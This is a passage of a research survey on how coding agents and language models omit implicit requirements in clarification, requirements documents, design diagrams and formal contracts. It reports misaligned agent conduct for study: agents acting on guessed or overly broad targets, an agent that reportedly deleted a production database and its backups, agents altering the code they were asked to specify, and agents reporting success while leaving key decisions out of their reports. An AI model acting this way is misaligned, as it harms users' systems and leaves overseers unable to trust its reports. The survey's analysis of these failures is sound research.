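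*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines "specification satisficing" as when an agent thinks of a design that meets a stated requirement but settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The definition builds on Jackson and Zave's framework. A design can satisfy a requirement given what the agent has concluded about the task, but still fail because that conclusion is wrong. For example, an agent that assumes patients can reach results only through their own list might filter the list but leave the individual pages unprotected. It would believe the results were private, but a patient could open someone else's by changing the web address.

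Yao and colleagues suggest that agents may also skip implicit requirements they recognise, partly because test-based rewards give no credit for meeting them and partly because the software that runs an agent often includes instructions to change as little as possible. Asking the client more questions wouldn't help in either case.

### What models ask about

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, looked at which kinds of missing detail models uncover. They took 101 descriptions of websites, removed 632 details, and had seven models interview a simulated client to recover them. The models could ask one question at a time, up to 20 in total. The details concerned interaction (how users operate the site), content (what information it shows) or style (how it looks). These are the shares each model recovered when it didn't write out its reasoning first:

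| Model | Interaction | Content | Style | Overall | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 46% | 1% | 32% | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 23% | under 1% | 19% | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 21% | 20% | 1% | 15% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 13% | under 1% | 13% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20% | 19% | under 1% | 13% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 16% | under 1% | 11% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 12% | under 1% | 8% | 6.4 |

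Style is the clearest example of a client choice, yet the models almost never asked about it successfully. Guessing may do little harm here, because a client can see a wrong colour at a glance and have it changed. The low scores for interaction are more worrying, because a mistake in how a site works is harder to spot.

GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 turns but recovered only 13% of the details, while GLM-4.7 recovered slightly more in about four turns. The exact number of questions GPT-5.2 asked is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by question type lists 437, but 20 turns in each of 101 interviews would make about 2,000. The models asked useful questions earlier when they wrote out their reasoning, but they didn't reliably recover more details.

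A wrong guess can do much more harm in operations work. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

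| Model | Surrounding tool | Asked | Acted safely | Wrong target or too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In the remaining runs, the agents mostly refused or stopped after a plan or trial run. When they did act, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time.

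How often an agent asked depended most on the model, but also on the tool it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, though they didn't test this.

Agents asked more when the target was unclear, but not when a mistake would do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared production systems, where errors would affect other people and be hard to undo. Under the decision rule, an agent should ask more as a wrong guess becomes more harmful, at least when the target is in doubt. Ji and colleagues point out that an unclear target suggests an obvious question, such as "which branch?", but danger alone does not. The models in this study were fairly small, and larger ones may be more careful.

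Agents can take a user's time into account when the prompt mentions it. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts that described the user either as available to help or as a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. Each question improved the result more when the prompt described the user's time as more valuable.

### Too few questions or too many

The case for asking more questions is that models do badly when they guess. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 programming problems and made three unclear versions of each by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the unclear problems and 89.02% once it had the missing information. It did worst on problems with vague terms such as "clean up", solving 6.71%. The gap is so large partly because the researchers deliberately removed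 information that the solution depended on, so it doesn't show how much guessing would hurt results on an ordinary request.

Silent errors are also hard to find later, because the code runs, the agent reports success, and other work builds on the wrong assumption. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car rental businesses. An agent meant to be working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

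But people stop paying attention if an agent interrupts them too often. Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic figures that Ji and colleagues cite. Some of those approvals are surely deliberate, but Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for adding a mode that interrupts less. Needless questions can also delay important ones, especially if one person supervises several agents.

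Poorly timed questions may make the software worse. When SWE-Clar's agents could question the client while coding instead of only beforehand, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, although they didn't test this directly.

Grouping related questions can reduce the burden of clarification. In ClarEval, where the prompt encouraged models to ask questions, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing technical conditions and needed an average of 1.5 turns to settle each one. It tended to put related questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and averaged 2.4 turns, often because it raised a further question only after an earlier one had been answered.

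In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to filter out questions whose answers wouldn't change the program. Their method generates many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. Finally, it asks up to five questions, using each answer to decide what to ask next.

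The researchers compared the questions with lists of the ones each task called for. Precision P is the share of a model's questions that were on the list, recall R is the share of the list that it asked about, and their combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CONTRA scored 41.2% on average across four models, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. The alternatives tended to either cover little of the list or ask few useful questions relative to the number they asked. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask, 59% of its questions were useful, but it covered only 15% of the list. An older method, ClarifyGPT, covered 37% with GPT-5-mini, but only 14% of its questions were useful.

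Better questions barely improved the final programs. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the unclear tasks, and 62.5% when it decided for itself what to ask. CONTRA still missed most of the listed questions, and as SWE-Clar showed, a model can get the right answer to a question and then fail to implement it.

For the clinic, CONTRA would also ask whether a patient may open another patient's results, which an expert wouldn't ask. The question is relevant, and the two answers produce programs that behave differently. CONTRA treats a question as settled only if it can cite text from the request that rules out one of the answers, and the clinic's request never mentions other patients. CONTRA can show that a question matters, but it needs domain knowledge to recognise that the answer is obvious.

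A less intrusive option is to let the agent choose and then show the user what it chose. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews each finished change and lists the decisions the request left open. On 40 small tasks, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which the agent had left out of its own report. In one demonstration, the user asked for support for Brotli, a compression format. The agent added it and reported success, but the feature only worked with a newer version of another component than the project required. Users with the older version would have had no Brotli support, although the new documentation described it.

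## Omissions in generated requirements documents and design models

Fang and colleagues' plugin lists an agent's decisions only after the agent has changed the code. Many teams try to make such decisions earlier by writing requirements and drawing a design first, and language models now draft both. Omissions are easier to correct in a draft than in a finished program, but only if someone notices them.

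### What the documents contain

A requirements document lists what the software must do, who will use it and what limits it must work within. It can express these requirements in several forms. A user story is one sentence naming a role, a goal and a reason: "As a patient, I want to see my test results online so that I don't have to phone the clinic." A use case describes one interaction step by step, including what must be true before it starts and what happens if something goes wrong. A business rule states a condition the software must enforce, such as that a patient cannot see another patient's results.

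A class diagram is closer to code. Each box represents a class, a kind of thing the software tracks, such as a patient or a test result. The box also lists the class's data and operations. Lines between the boxes show how the classes relate. An association links things that can exist independently, such as a patient and a doctor. A composition links a whole to parts that can't outlive it, so deleting a blood test also deletes its readings. Inheritance marks one class as a special case of another, for example a nurse as a kind of staff member.

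Generated requirements documents and design models can omit implicit requirements. For example, a patient's user story for a clinic system may mention "my test results" without specifying that the system must block access to everyone else's. If the clinic's class diagram includes patients and results but no access log, a programmer who follows it will build a system that can't show who opened a result.

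### How researchers measure completeness

*Quality Evaluation of Software Functional Requirements Generated by LLMs*, by Lourenço, Bezerra and Marques, draws on earlier work to define complete requirements as those that cover all relevant conditions, including exceptions and constraints. Nobody has a list of every relevant condition, so researchers have to approximate one.

One way to measure omissions is to compare the model's document with a reference that an expert wrote, using recall and precision as Fang and colleagues did for questions. Recall is the share of the reference that the model included, and precision is the share of the model's items that are in the reference. Suppose the expert's document for the clinic has 20 requirements and the model writes 16, of which 12 match. Recall is 12/20 = 60% because the model omitted 8 requirements, and precision is 12/16 = 75% because it added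 4 that are not in the reference. Both measures count every item equally, so omitting confidentiality lowers recall by the same amount as omitting a date format.

Other researchers ask people to rate how complete a document seems, without comparing it to a reference. Lourenço and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of generated requirements and found little testing in industry and no shared benchmark, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable.

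### Classes that the text only implies

The clearest evidence of omissions in design models comes from Liang, Liang and Wang (2026), in *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*. They gave three language models written requirements for a car park, a cinema booking site and Stack Overflow, then compared the models' class diagrams with expert diagrams of 13 to 28 classes. They took the expert diagrams from a public collection of system designs and checked their quality themselves.

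They sorted the experts' classes into three groups. Core classes correspond to things the requirements mention, such as a film. Implicit classes follow from unstated business rules or knowledge of the domain. Management classes support the running of the system, for example by controlling permissions or keeping logs, and the requirements don't mention them either. The table shows how many of the experts' classes each model included:

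| Kind of class | Expert diagrams | GPT-4 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 47 | 28 (59.6%) | 44 (93.6%) | 36 (76.6%) |
| Implicit | 7 | 2 (28.6%) | 3 (42.9%) | 5 (71.4%) |
| Management | 10 | 0 (0%) | 1 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

Liang and colleagues give "Administrator" as an example of a management class. Somebody at a cinema has to add films and set showtimes, and customers shouldn't be able to. An expert would infer that only an administrator may change the listings, and would draw a class for that role. The *Summary* of a cinema exercise on the programming-course site Educative also gives administrators control of the film and show listings. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 drew none of the experts' management classes, so a programmer working from their diagrams would have to work out who may edit the listings.

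A design can enforce a rule without having a class for it. Instead of drawing an Administrator class, for example, a designer could give every user account a "role" field and check it before each change. That could enforce the same rule, but the design would get no credit for it in a count of matching classes. Some choices in the expert diagrams also were not dictated by the requirements, and another expert might have left out some of the management classes.

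The samples are also small. With only seven implicit classes, one more match raises a model's score by 14 percentage points, and eight of the ten management classes come from the cinema system. The paper is also inconsistent about how many diagrams the models drew. Its method description reports one attempt per model and system, with no selection, but its limitations discussion reports keeping the best of three. If the second account is right, a typical attempt would have scored lower.

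The models date from March 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But o1-preview's results suggest that general improvement might not help equally with every kind of class. Compared with GPT-4, it found far more of the core classes, nearly all of them, but only one more implicit class and one more management class.

The lines between classes can also carry unstated rules. On Stack Overflow, the experts drew a question and its answers as a composition, which means that deleting the question deletes the answers. DeepSeek-R1 drew an ordinary association, which leaves open what happens to them. To score such mistakes, Liang and colleagues used

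E = Σ n_i w_i

where n_i is the number of errors of type i and w_i is a weight for how serious they are. A missing association has a weight of 0.4, as does a composition drawn as an association. An association drawn as a composition has a weight of 0.3, and an unnecessary association 0.1. GPT-4's car park diagram left out four necessary associations and turned four others into stronger relationships, so it scored 4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.8, the worst result of the nine. The three researchers chose the weights themselves.

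### Repairing the diagrams

Liang and colleagues then tried to fix the diagrams with further prompts. To recover missing classes, they told the models to look for five kinds of thing: physical objects, roles, events worth recording, interactions, and concepts that need explaining. The models had to list the classes the system needed and redraw the diagram.

This raised average coverage of core classes from 71% to 85% in the six diagrams that had been missing some. Across all nine diagrams, coverage rose from 80.5% to 89.9%, a gain of 12 classes in total. Coverage of implicit and management classes improved only slightly, even though the prompt listed administrators among its examples of roles. The paper gives no figures for these classes.

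Liang and colleagues explain that generic rules can't replace engineering experience with a particular kind of system. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It asked for the classes required "according to the following system requirements", which directed the models to a text that doesn't mention management classes.

To correct the relationships, the researchers had each model explain the different types of line before it redrew the relationships. The weighted error score fell by 46% on average, though DeepSeek-R1 still didn't draw the relationship between a question and its answers as a composition. After a similar repair for inheritance, the models' diagrams included 69% of the experts' inheritance groups, up from 53%. The paper calls the 69% a repair rate, but the improvement was about 17 percentage points.

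The only kind of repair that worked every time was telling a model exactly which structural fault a program called SDMetrics had found in its diagram. Such faults include a class that nothing uses and two classes that depend on each other in a circle. But SDMetrics can only examine what is in a diagram. It found no faults in DeepSeek-R1's three diagrams, even though they had none of the experts' management classes. Tools that look for missing requirements need some other source of information about what should be there.

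### Comparisons with human authors

Models look much better when people compare model-written documents with human-written ones. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025) collected software ideas from 50 people. For each idea, GPT-4 wrote a list of user stories from a single prompt, and a freelancer with relevant skills had an hour to write another list by hand. The person with the idea then rated both lists without knowing which was which.

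GPT-4's lists averaged 8.45 and the freelancers' lists 7.35 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the original idea. The mean difference of 1.12 points was statistically significant. GPT-4's lists cost about 6 cents each, compared with $100 for a freelancer's.

The result for completeness is much weaker. Participants could rate a list "not complete", "fairly complete" or "fully complete". The share who chose "fairly complete" was 10.2 percentage points higher for GPT-4, but the overall difference in ratings was far from significant (p = 0.877), so the ratings do not show that GPT-4's lists were more complete.

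The instructions also differed. Hymel and Johnson asked GPT-4 for at least 40 stories, because it had written very few in early tests without a minimum, but asked the freelancers for at least 20. GPT-4's lists were about five stories longer on average. Freelancers who had questions got no answers and had to guess, so they couldn't use the interview skills that make a human analyst valuable. Crowdbotics, where both researchers work, sponsored the study.

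*Adapt the Object to the Subject* (Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Krishna and colleagues in which GPT-4 and CodeLlama wrote requirements documents about as complete and consistent as those of entry-level engineers. This is useful to a company that would otherwise give the job to a new graduate, but it doesn't rule out large omissions, since the students in Aranda and colleagues' experiments identified only about half of what they should have found.

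*ReqBrain* (Habib, Graziotin and Wagner, 2025) trained a small open model on about 80% of a collection of 242 well-written requirements and kept the rest for testing. Four raters with software experience tried to tell the model's requirements from human ones and were right 50.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The researchers then gave the model real specifications for three educational programs and asked it to add to them. The raters scored 128 additions from 1 to 5 on whether they met a missing need and whether they made the specification more complete. The median was 4 on both questions.

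Newer models also write convincing requirements. Unterbusch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 generate requirements for systems that 31 practitioners had described from their own work. The practitioners found the generated requirements closer to what they might see on the job than requirements from public datasets. But the researchers had told GPT-5.5 that its list didn't need to be complete, so this result can't be used to judge what the model omits.

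### Finding the functions but missing the rules

A single document can be nearly complete in one respect and have many gaps in another. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted web application functional requirements generation*, tested four models on software for an Indian institute's student dining halls, or "messes". Students use the software to register for meals and claim a rebate when they are away, while a caretaker and a warden run the halls. The institute had already built the system, so the researchers had a detailed specification to use as a reference.

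Each model received a description of the system and wrote use cases, business rules and workflows (sequences of steps that involve several people):

| Model | Use cases matched, of 25 | Business rules matched, of 10 | Business rules written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 2 | 25 |

Claude and Gemini found every use case but no more than three of the ten rules. All the models except Gemini found all four workflows. The researchers rated the rules the models did write highly for correct language and clear wording, so someone who checked only the writing would have had little reason to suspect that other rules were missing.

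The low scores for rules don't all reflect missed implicit requirements. For example, anyone designing the system could infer part of the reference rule on rebates, that a student who isn't registered for meals can't claim one. But the same rule also lets the caretaker exceed the usual limits if the student supplies extra documents. That exception is the client's choice, and a designer couldn't infer it from knowledge of dining halls because another institute might not allow it.

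The reference also contains an error. Its description of the rebate rule requires both a valid reason and an absence within the permitted length, but the formal version joins these conditions with "or". The formal version would therefore approve a rebate for an absence of any length if the reason was valid. A language model that correctly wrote "and" would not have matched the reference.

### Needs that never reached the page

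Some requirements are missing because the model never received the information behind them. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues (2025) worked with Fincons, an IT consulting company, on a system that tracks where and when broadcasters may show a film. Fincons analysts had written 19 user stories for one part of the system. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 the presentations and meeting notes the analysts had worked from.

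All three models missed several of the same stories. Pasquale and colleagues attribute this to the analysts' tacit knowledge of the project, which the documents barely mentioned or left out. This supports Breaux and Singhal's prediction that models will do poorly where people haven't written their knowledge down.

However, the procedure may have caused some of the omissions. Two of the models could read only short texts, so a model first summarised the documents, with instructions to leave out details such as locations and countries. Those details could matter for software that manages rights by territory. The researchers also ran each model 30 times and chose stories that came up often. This removed odd results, but it could have removed a correct story that a model produced only once or twice.

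An automatic checker found faults of form in 37% of the analysts' stories, compared with 10% of those generated by GPT-4o and 7% of those generated by Llama. But the analyst who had written the original documents found that the models listed features without specifying what to build. She estimated that the models would cut the time to draft these documents by 10% to 15%.

Interviews give a model more information. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to analyse 12 interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Their system, LENS, extracts the needs that interviewees stated, then suggests others based on what they said about their work and which tools the company has.

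LENS reached 100% recall and 73% precision on stated needs. These figures come from the best of four settings for how random the model's output was, and the reported percentages imply that the reference list had only 16 needs.

LENS also suggested 104 needs that nobody had stated. For example, one interview showed that checking recorded calls by ear took each analyst two hours a month, so LENS proposed transcribing the calls automatically. Two experts from the company judged, on average, that 75% of the suggestions would save time, but they agreed only moderately about which ones.

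Sivakumar and colleagues call these latent requirements and define them as plausible opportunities for new software, which is a looser standard than the one for implicit requirements. Automatic transcription would make a call-quality system more convenient, but a clinic's system would be unacceptable without confidentiality. The study had no list of all the unstated needs in the interviews, so we know how useful LENS's suggestions seemed but not how many needs it missed.

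### Why the results disagree

The studies mostly agree on how well models capture what the text mentions. The better models found nearly all the core classes, all the use cases and all the stated needs, but they did much worse on management classes and business rules, which the text often leaves out. The same document will therefore look more complete if the measure counts mainly features than if it counts rules.

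Ratings also tend to favour the models because people judge the requirements they see and overlook the missing ones. Habib and colleagues' raters scored each added requirement separately, so requirements that were still missing could not lower any rating. Hymel and Johnson asked about whole documents, but their raters had written the original descriptions. A clinic manager who finds confidentiality too obvious to mention may not notice that the generated document omits it too.

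Comparing a document with a reference can reveal such gaps, but it tends to overstate omissions because it treats one expert's design as the right answer and penalises a model for different but equally good choices. The true rate of omission probably lies between the two methods' estimates. Researchers could estimate it more precisely by having several experts write references independently and counting only the requirements that all of them included. This would mostly exclude client choices and matters of style, which the experts would settle differently.

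Models should also find the car park and cinema booking exercises easier than the private, specialised consulting project, because these are standard exercises with published solutions that the models may have seen in training. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and scoring, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the domain. Even in the textbook exercises, the models left out management classes.

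### Invented and redundant requirements

Models also add requirements that nobody needs. Claude wrote 25 business rules for the dining halls, but only two matched the reference. Many of its rules repeated information, and Gupta and colleagues gave Claude the lowest score for consistency. In the consulting project, GPT-4o split one of the analysts' stories about searching into six, with different users and search filters. This repetition gives a reviewer more to read and makes real gaps harder to spot, even though it adds no false requirements.

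Other additions are wrong. Six of the 22 needs that LENS extracted as stated had not been stated. In four cases, someone had described a task that people did by hand, and the model recorded a request to automate it, against its instructions. In the other two, it listed a need for automation that the company already had. In one of these, the speaker had only been checking a fact, in a sentence that ended with "right?"

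LENS's suggestions about unstated needs had a different weakness. In about half of their comments, the experts said the reasoning lacked technical detail, and in another 16% they said the company's tools couldn't do what LENS proposed. A model that looks for more unstated needs will probably also make more suggestions with these flaws, so a recall score means little without a precision score.

Some extras are useful requirements that the reference lacks. For the dining halls, Claude suggested letting staff send an announcement to a particular group instead of everyone, which Gupta and colleagues considered an improvement. They also welcomed DeepSeek's rule that students must request special food at least three days in advance. Some notice period makes sense because a kitchen has to buy ingredients, but three days is an unsupported assumption unless the institute chose it. A programmer reading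 the specification can't tell that the model made it up.

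## Omissions in generated formal specifications

A requirement written in logic has a precise meaning, and software can check whether a program meets it for every possible input. This makes formal specifications attractive when nobody reads the code closely, and language models can now write these specifications. But verification covers only what is in the specification, so a program can pass verification and still lack a check that any expert would expect.

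### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

The formal specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition describes what must hold before the function runs, and the postcondition what must hold when it finishes. Programmers call the pair a contract. Tony Hoare's notation from 1969 writes it around the function:

{P} F(x) {Q}

A function meets its formal specification if, whenever the precondition holds for the input, the postcondition holds after the function runs. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list isn't empty. Its postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

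A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its contract. It translates both into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which looks for a proof that covers every input the precondition allows. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this checks the program against SPEC, but not whether SPEC and the domain knowledge together are enough to meet the client's requirements.

Removing requirements from a contract can't invalidate a proof, because of a basic rule of Hoare's logic:

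if {P} F(x) {Q}, and P′ ⇒ P, and Q ⇒ Q′, then {P′} F(x) {Q′}

Because the arrow means "implies", a correct program stays correct if someone deletes a condition from the postcondition or adds one to the precondition. Suppose the postcondition of a sorting function requires only that the output be as long as the input. Prasetya and colleagues point out that a function that sorts the list backwards would meet this postcondition. A function that returns the list unchanged would also meet it.

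### A letter-case function that passes

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show a contract that a language model wrote for a function called changeCase. The function turns a lowercase letter into its capital and a capital into its lowercase letter, and returns any other character unchanged. In simplified notation, the contract is:

requires 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
ensures if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z'

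The verifier accepted it, but the postcondition is too weak. It allows "a" to become any capital letter and doesn't restrict the output for capitals at all, so a function that returned "Q" for every input would meet this contract. The precondition is too strong. It excludes characters such as "+" and "~" that the function handles correctly, so the proof gives no guarantee about them.

One way to find such faults is to make mutants, which are copies of the function with deliberate bugs, and count how many fail verification. With this contract, 36% of the mutants failed verification, compared with 9% for an empty contract and 94% for an exact postcondition. This percentage shows that the contract is poor, but not which line to change. Correcting the precondition raised the percentage only to 39%.

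### A contract for the clinic

A model that translated "return the test result" directly might write this contract:

getResult(caller, id) returns r
requires id ∈ Results
ensures r = Results[id]

A one-line function that looks up the result and returns it meets this contract. The contract specifies the exact output for every valid request, but its postcondition doesn't refer to the caller, so the function can be proved correct and still let any patient get anyone's result.

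To add confidentiality, let maySee(caller, id) be true if the caller is the patient whose result it is or someone treating that patient. The postcondition becomes:

ensures if maySee(caller, id), then r = Results[id]
ensures if not maySee(caller, id), then r = DENIED

The one-line function now fails verification because it gives one patient another's result instead of a refusal. The programmer has to add a check.

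The placement of the condition matters. If the designer wrote "requires maySee(caller, id)" and kept the original postcondition, the one-line function would verify again, because the contract would not specify what happens for other callers. Any verified code that calls the function would then need a proof that the caller has permission. A request from a web browser comes from outside the verified code, so some code would still have to check permission when the request arrives. The contract covers only this function, and a second function that emails results would need the same protection. An invariant stating that no response contains a result its recipient is not allowed to see would cover both.

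The two faulty contracts need different remedies. The changeCase contract is a weak formalisation, which fails to capture behaviour that the model was shown. A closer reading of the code would fix it. The clinic's first contract captures the request accurately but misses an implicit requirement, which the model would not find by rereading the request.

### How complete generated contracts are

On functions from real projects, models often write postconditions that are true but incomplete. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested five models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. The models worked from a function's code, its comments or both. Zhang and Zhai counted a set of postconditions as correct if it held throughout the project's own tests, and as complete if it also failed on every mutant. Each function had about 24 mutants on average.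 These are the results for a single attempt, averaged over the three kinds of input:

| Model | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% |

Claude's specifications were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often. In five attempts, GPT-5 produced at least one complete set 44.6% of the time, and Claude 29.2%. When Claude worked from code alone, its completeness fell from 38.8% for functions under 20 lines to 7.6% for those of 40 lines or more.

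Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that correct but incomplete sets of postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude had failed to catch. In 78% of cases, the postconditions constrained the function's return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range. In 16%, they left part of an object's stored data unconstrained. In the other 6%, they lacked a basic guard and crashed on a bad value instead of rejecting it. Simple return values, such as a single number, were involved in 34% of all cases, so complicated outputs don't explain all of the omissions.

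The standard is strict because one surviving mutant makes a set incomplete. Misu and colleagues used a more lenient standard and still found many weak contracts. They examined 14,936 contracts that a verifier had accepted for short Java functions. Six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools produced the rest. Of the contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition at all. In about another 5.6%, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.

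Misu and colleagues then gave the verifier known inputs with correct and altered outputs, and calculated two scores for each postcondition:

correctness = correct outputs accepted / correct outputs checked
completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs checked

Only 35.6% of the contracts scored at least 0.75 on both. Two human raters agreed with this test about whether a contract was adequate in 67 of 100 cases, so the figure is approximate. The clearest failures came from Houdini, one of the older tools. It had the highest verification rate, 94.2% on one benchmark, but about nine in ten of its verified contracts with a postcondition were trivially true because their preconditions ruled out every valid input.

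Coding agents wrote adequate contracts more often when they were given these scores while they worked. For Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of adequate contracts rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. For Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%. But the share of Claude Code's contracts that verified on the harder benchmark fell from 68% to 45%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

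### Contracts from descriptions and tests

Prasetya and colleagues gave 24 models descriptions of 40 small programs, with a few example inputs and outputs but no code. The models had to write conditions that accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Commercial models did better than open ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Preconditions were generally easier than postconditions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

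No model solved the task of finding the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. The postconditions from Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests, but they also counted repeated digits, as in "11". The description specified letters, so these postconditions formalised a stated requirement too weakly. Tests can miss such errors. The hand-written tests exercised every branch of the programs, yet 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed them failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

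Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They removed the contracts from 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and asked models to restore them. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel and revising after each error message, got 98.2% of the programs to verify within eight attempts. The models' contracts were logically equivalent to the experts' in 106 of the 110 programs. Of the remaining four, three had preconditions that were too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong.

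The models had the code, a description in comments and a set of tests, and the verifier had to prove each test's expected result from the contract alone. One program searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude wrote a contract requiring that −1 mean "absent" and any position from 0 upwards be a correct match. The code verified, but the tests failed because the contract also allowed results such as −7, which had no defined meaning. Another attempt required the first matching position, although the description allowed any match. Faria and colleagues caught this with a test that was supposed to fail. When they reran the four faulty contracts with such tests, Claude corrected all of them.

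Most of these programs are standard exercises such as binary search and sorting, so the results may not carry over to larger software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real issues reported in Python projects as tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of them unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

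The most common fault was a specification that constrained only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. But they also report failure rates of 51% for specifications from resolved issues and 92% for those from unresolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below 50%.

### Weak formalisations and missed requirements

These studies mostly measure weak formalisation, because they judge a contract against existing code or an expert's answer to a fully described task:

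| Study | What the model received | What its contract had to match | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhai | Code, comments or both | The behaviour of the existing code | Mostly weak formalisation |
| Misu and colleagues | Code with descriptive names removed | The outputs of that code | Weak formalisation |
| Prasetya and colleagues | A description and examples | An expert's contract, on test cases | Weak formalisation |
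| Faria and colleagues | Code, comments and tests | An expert's contract | Weak formalisation |
| Ma and colleagues | A real issue and its project | The behaviour the issue calls for, which hidden tests help define | A mixture of both |

Zhang and Zhai's results are partly an exception when models saw only comments, because a mutant could change behaviour that the comments never mentioned. The gap between correctness and completeness was widest in this setting. But some of the unmentioned behaviour was surely the programmer's own choice, which no model could have inferred. The issues in SWE-Proof are also vague enough that a model could miss a requirement either way.

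If the existing function returned results to everyone, the clinic's first contract would get the top score of 1 on both of Misu and colleagues' measures, because it would accept every correct output and reject every altered one. A contract that added confidentiality could score lower. If a test case had a patient requesting someone else's result, the leaked result would count as the correct output, and the safer contract would reject it. In Zhang and Zhai's sample of 50 incorrect postconditions, 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. Such requirements are usually mistakes, but a benchmark built from existing code offers no way to identify those the code should have met.

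Giving a model the written requirements as well as the code doesn't fully prevent omissions. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when the code was wrong, models sometimes copied the error into the specification or wrote a specification too weak to expose it.

Timing requirements come closer to testing inference. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) had GPT-4o translate 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until". In one example, the system had to output a weighted average only until certain conditions ended that mode, and GPT-4o left out the "until". The wording only hinted at this limit, so the model had to infer part of the meaning, whereas the clinic's request contains no hint about other patients.

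A scoring method from Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, could measure missed requirements directly. They compare a model's contract with a list of obligations that people have compiled for each problem. If g is an obligation on the list and s is the relevant part of the model's contract, the contract covers g when

g ⊨ s, if g is a precondition
s ⊨ g, if g is a postcondition

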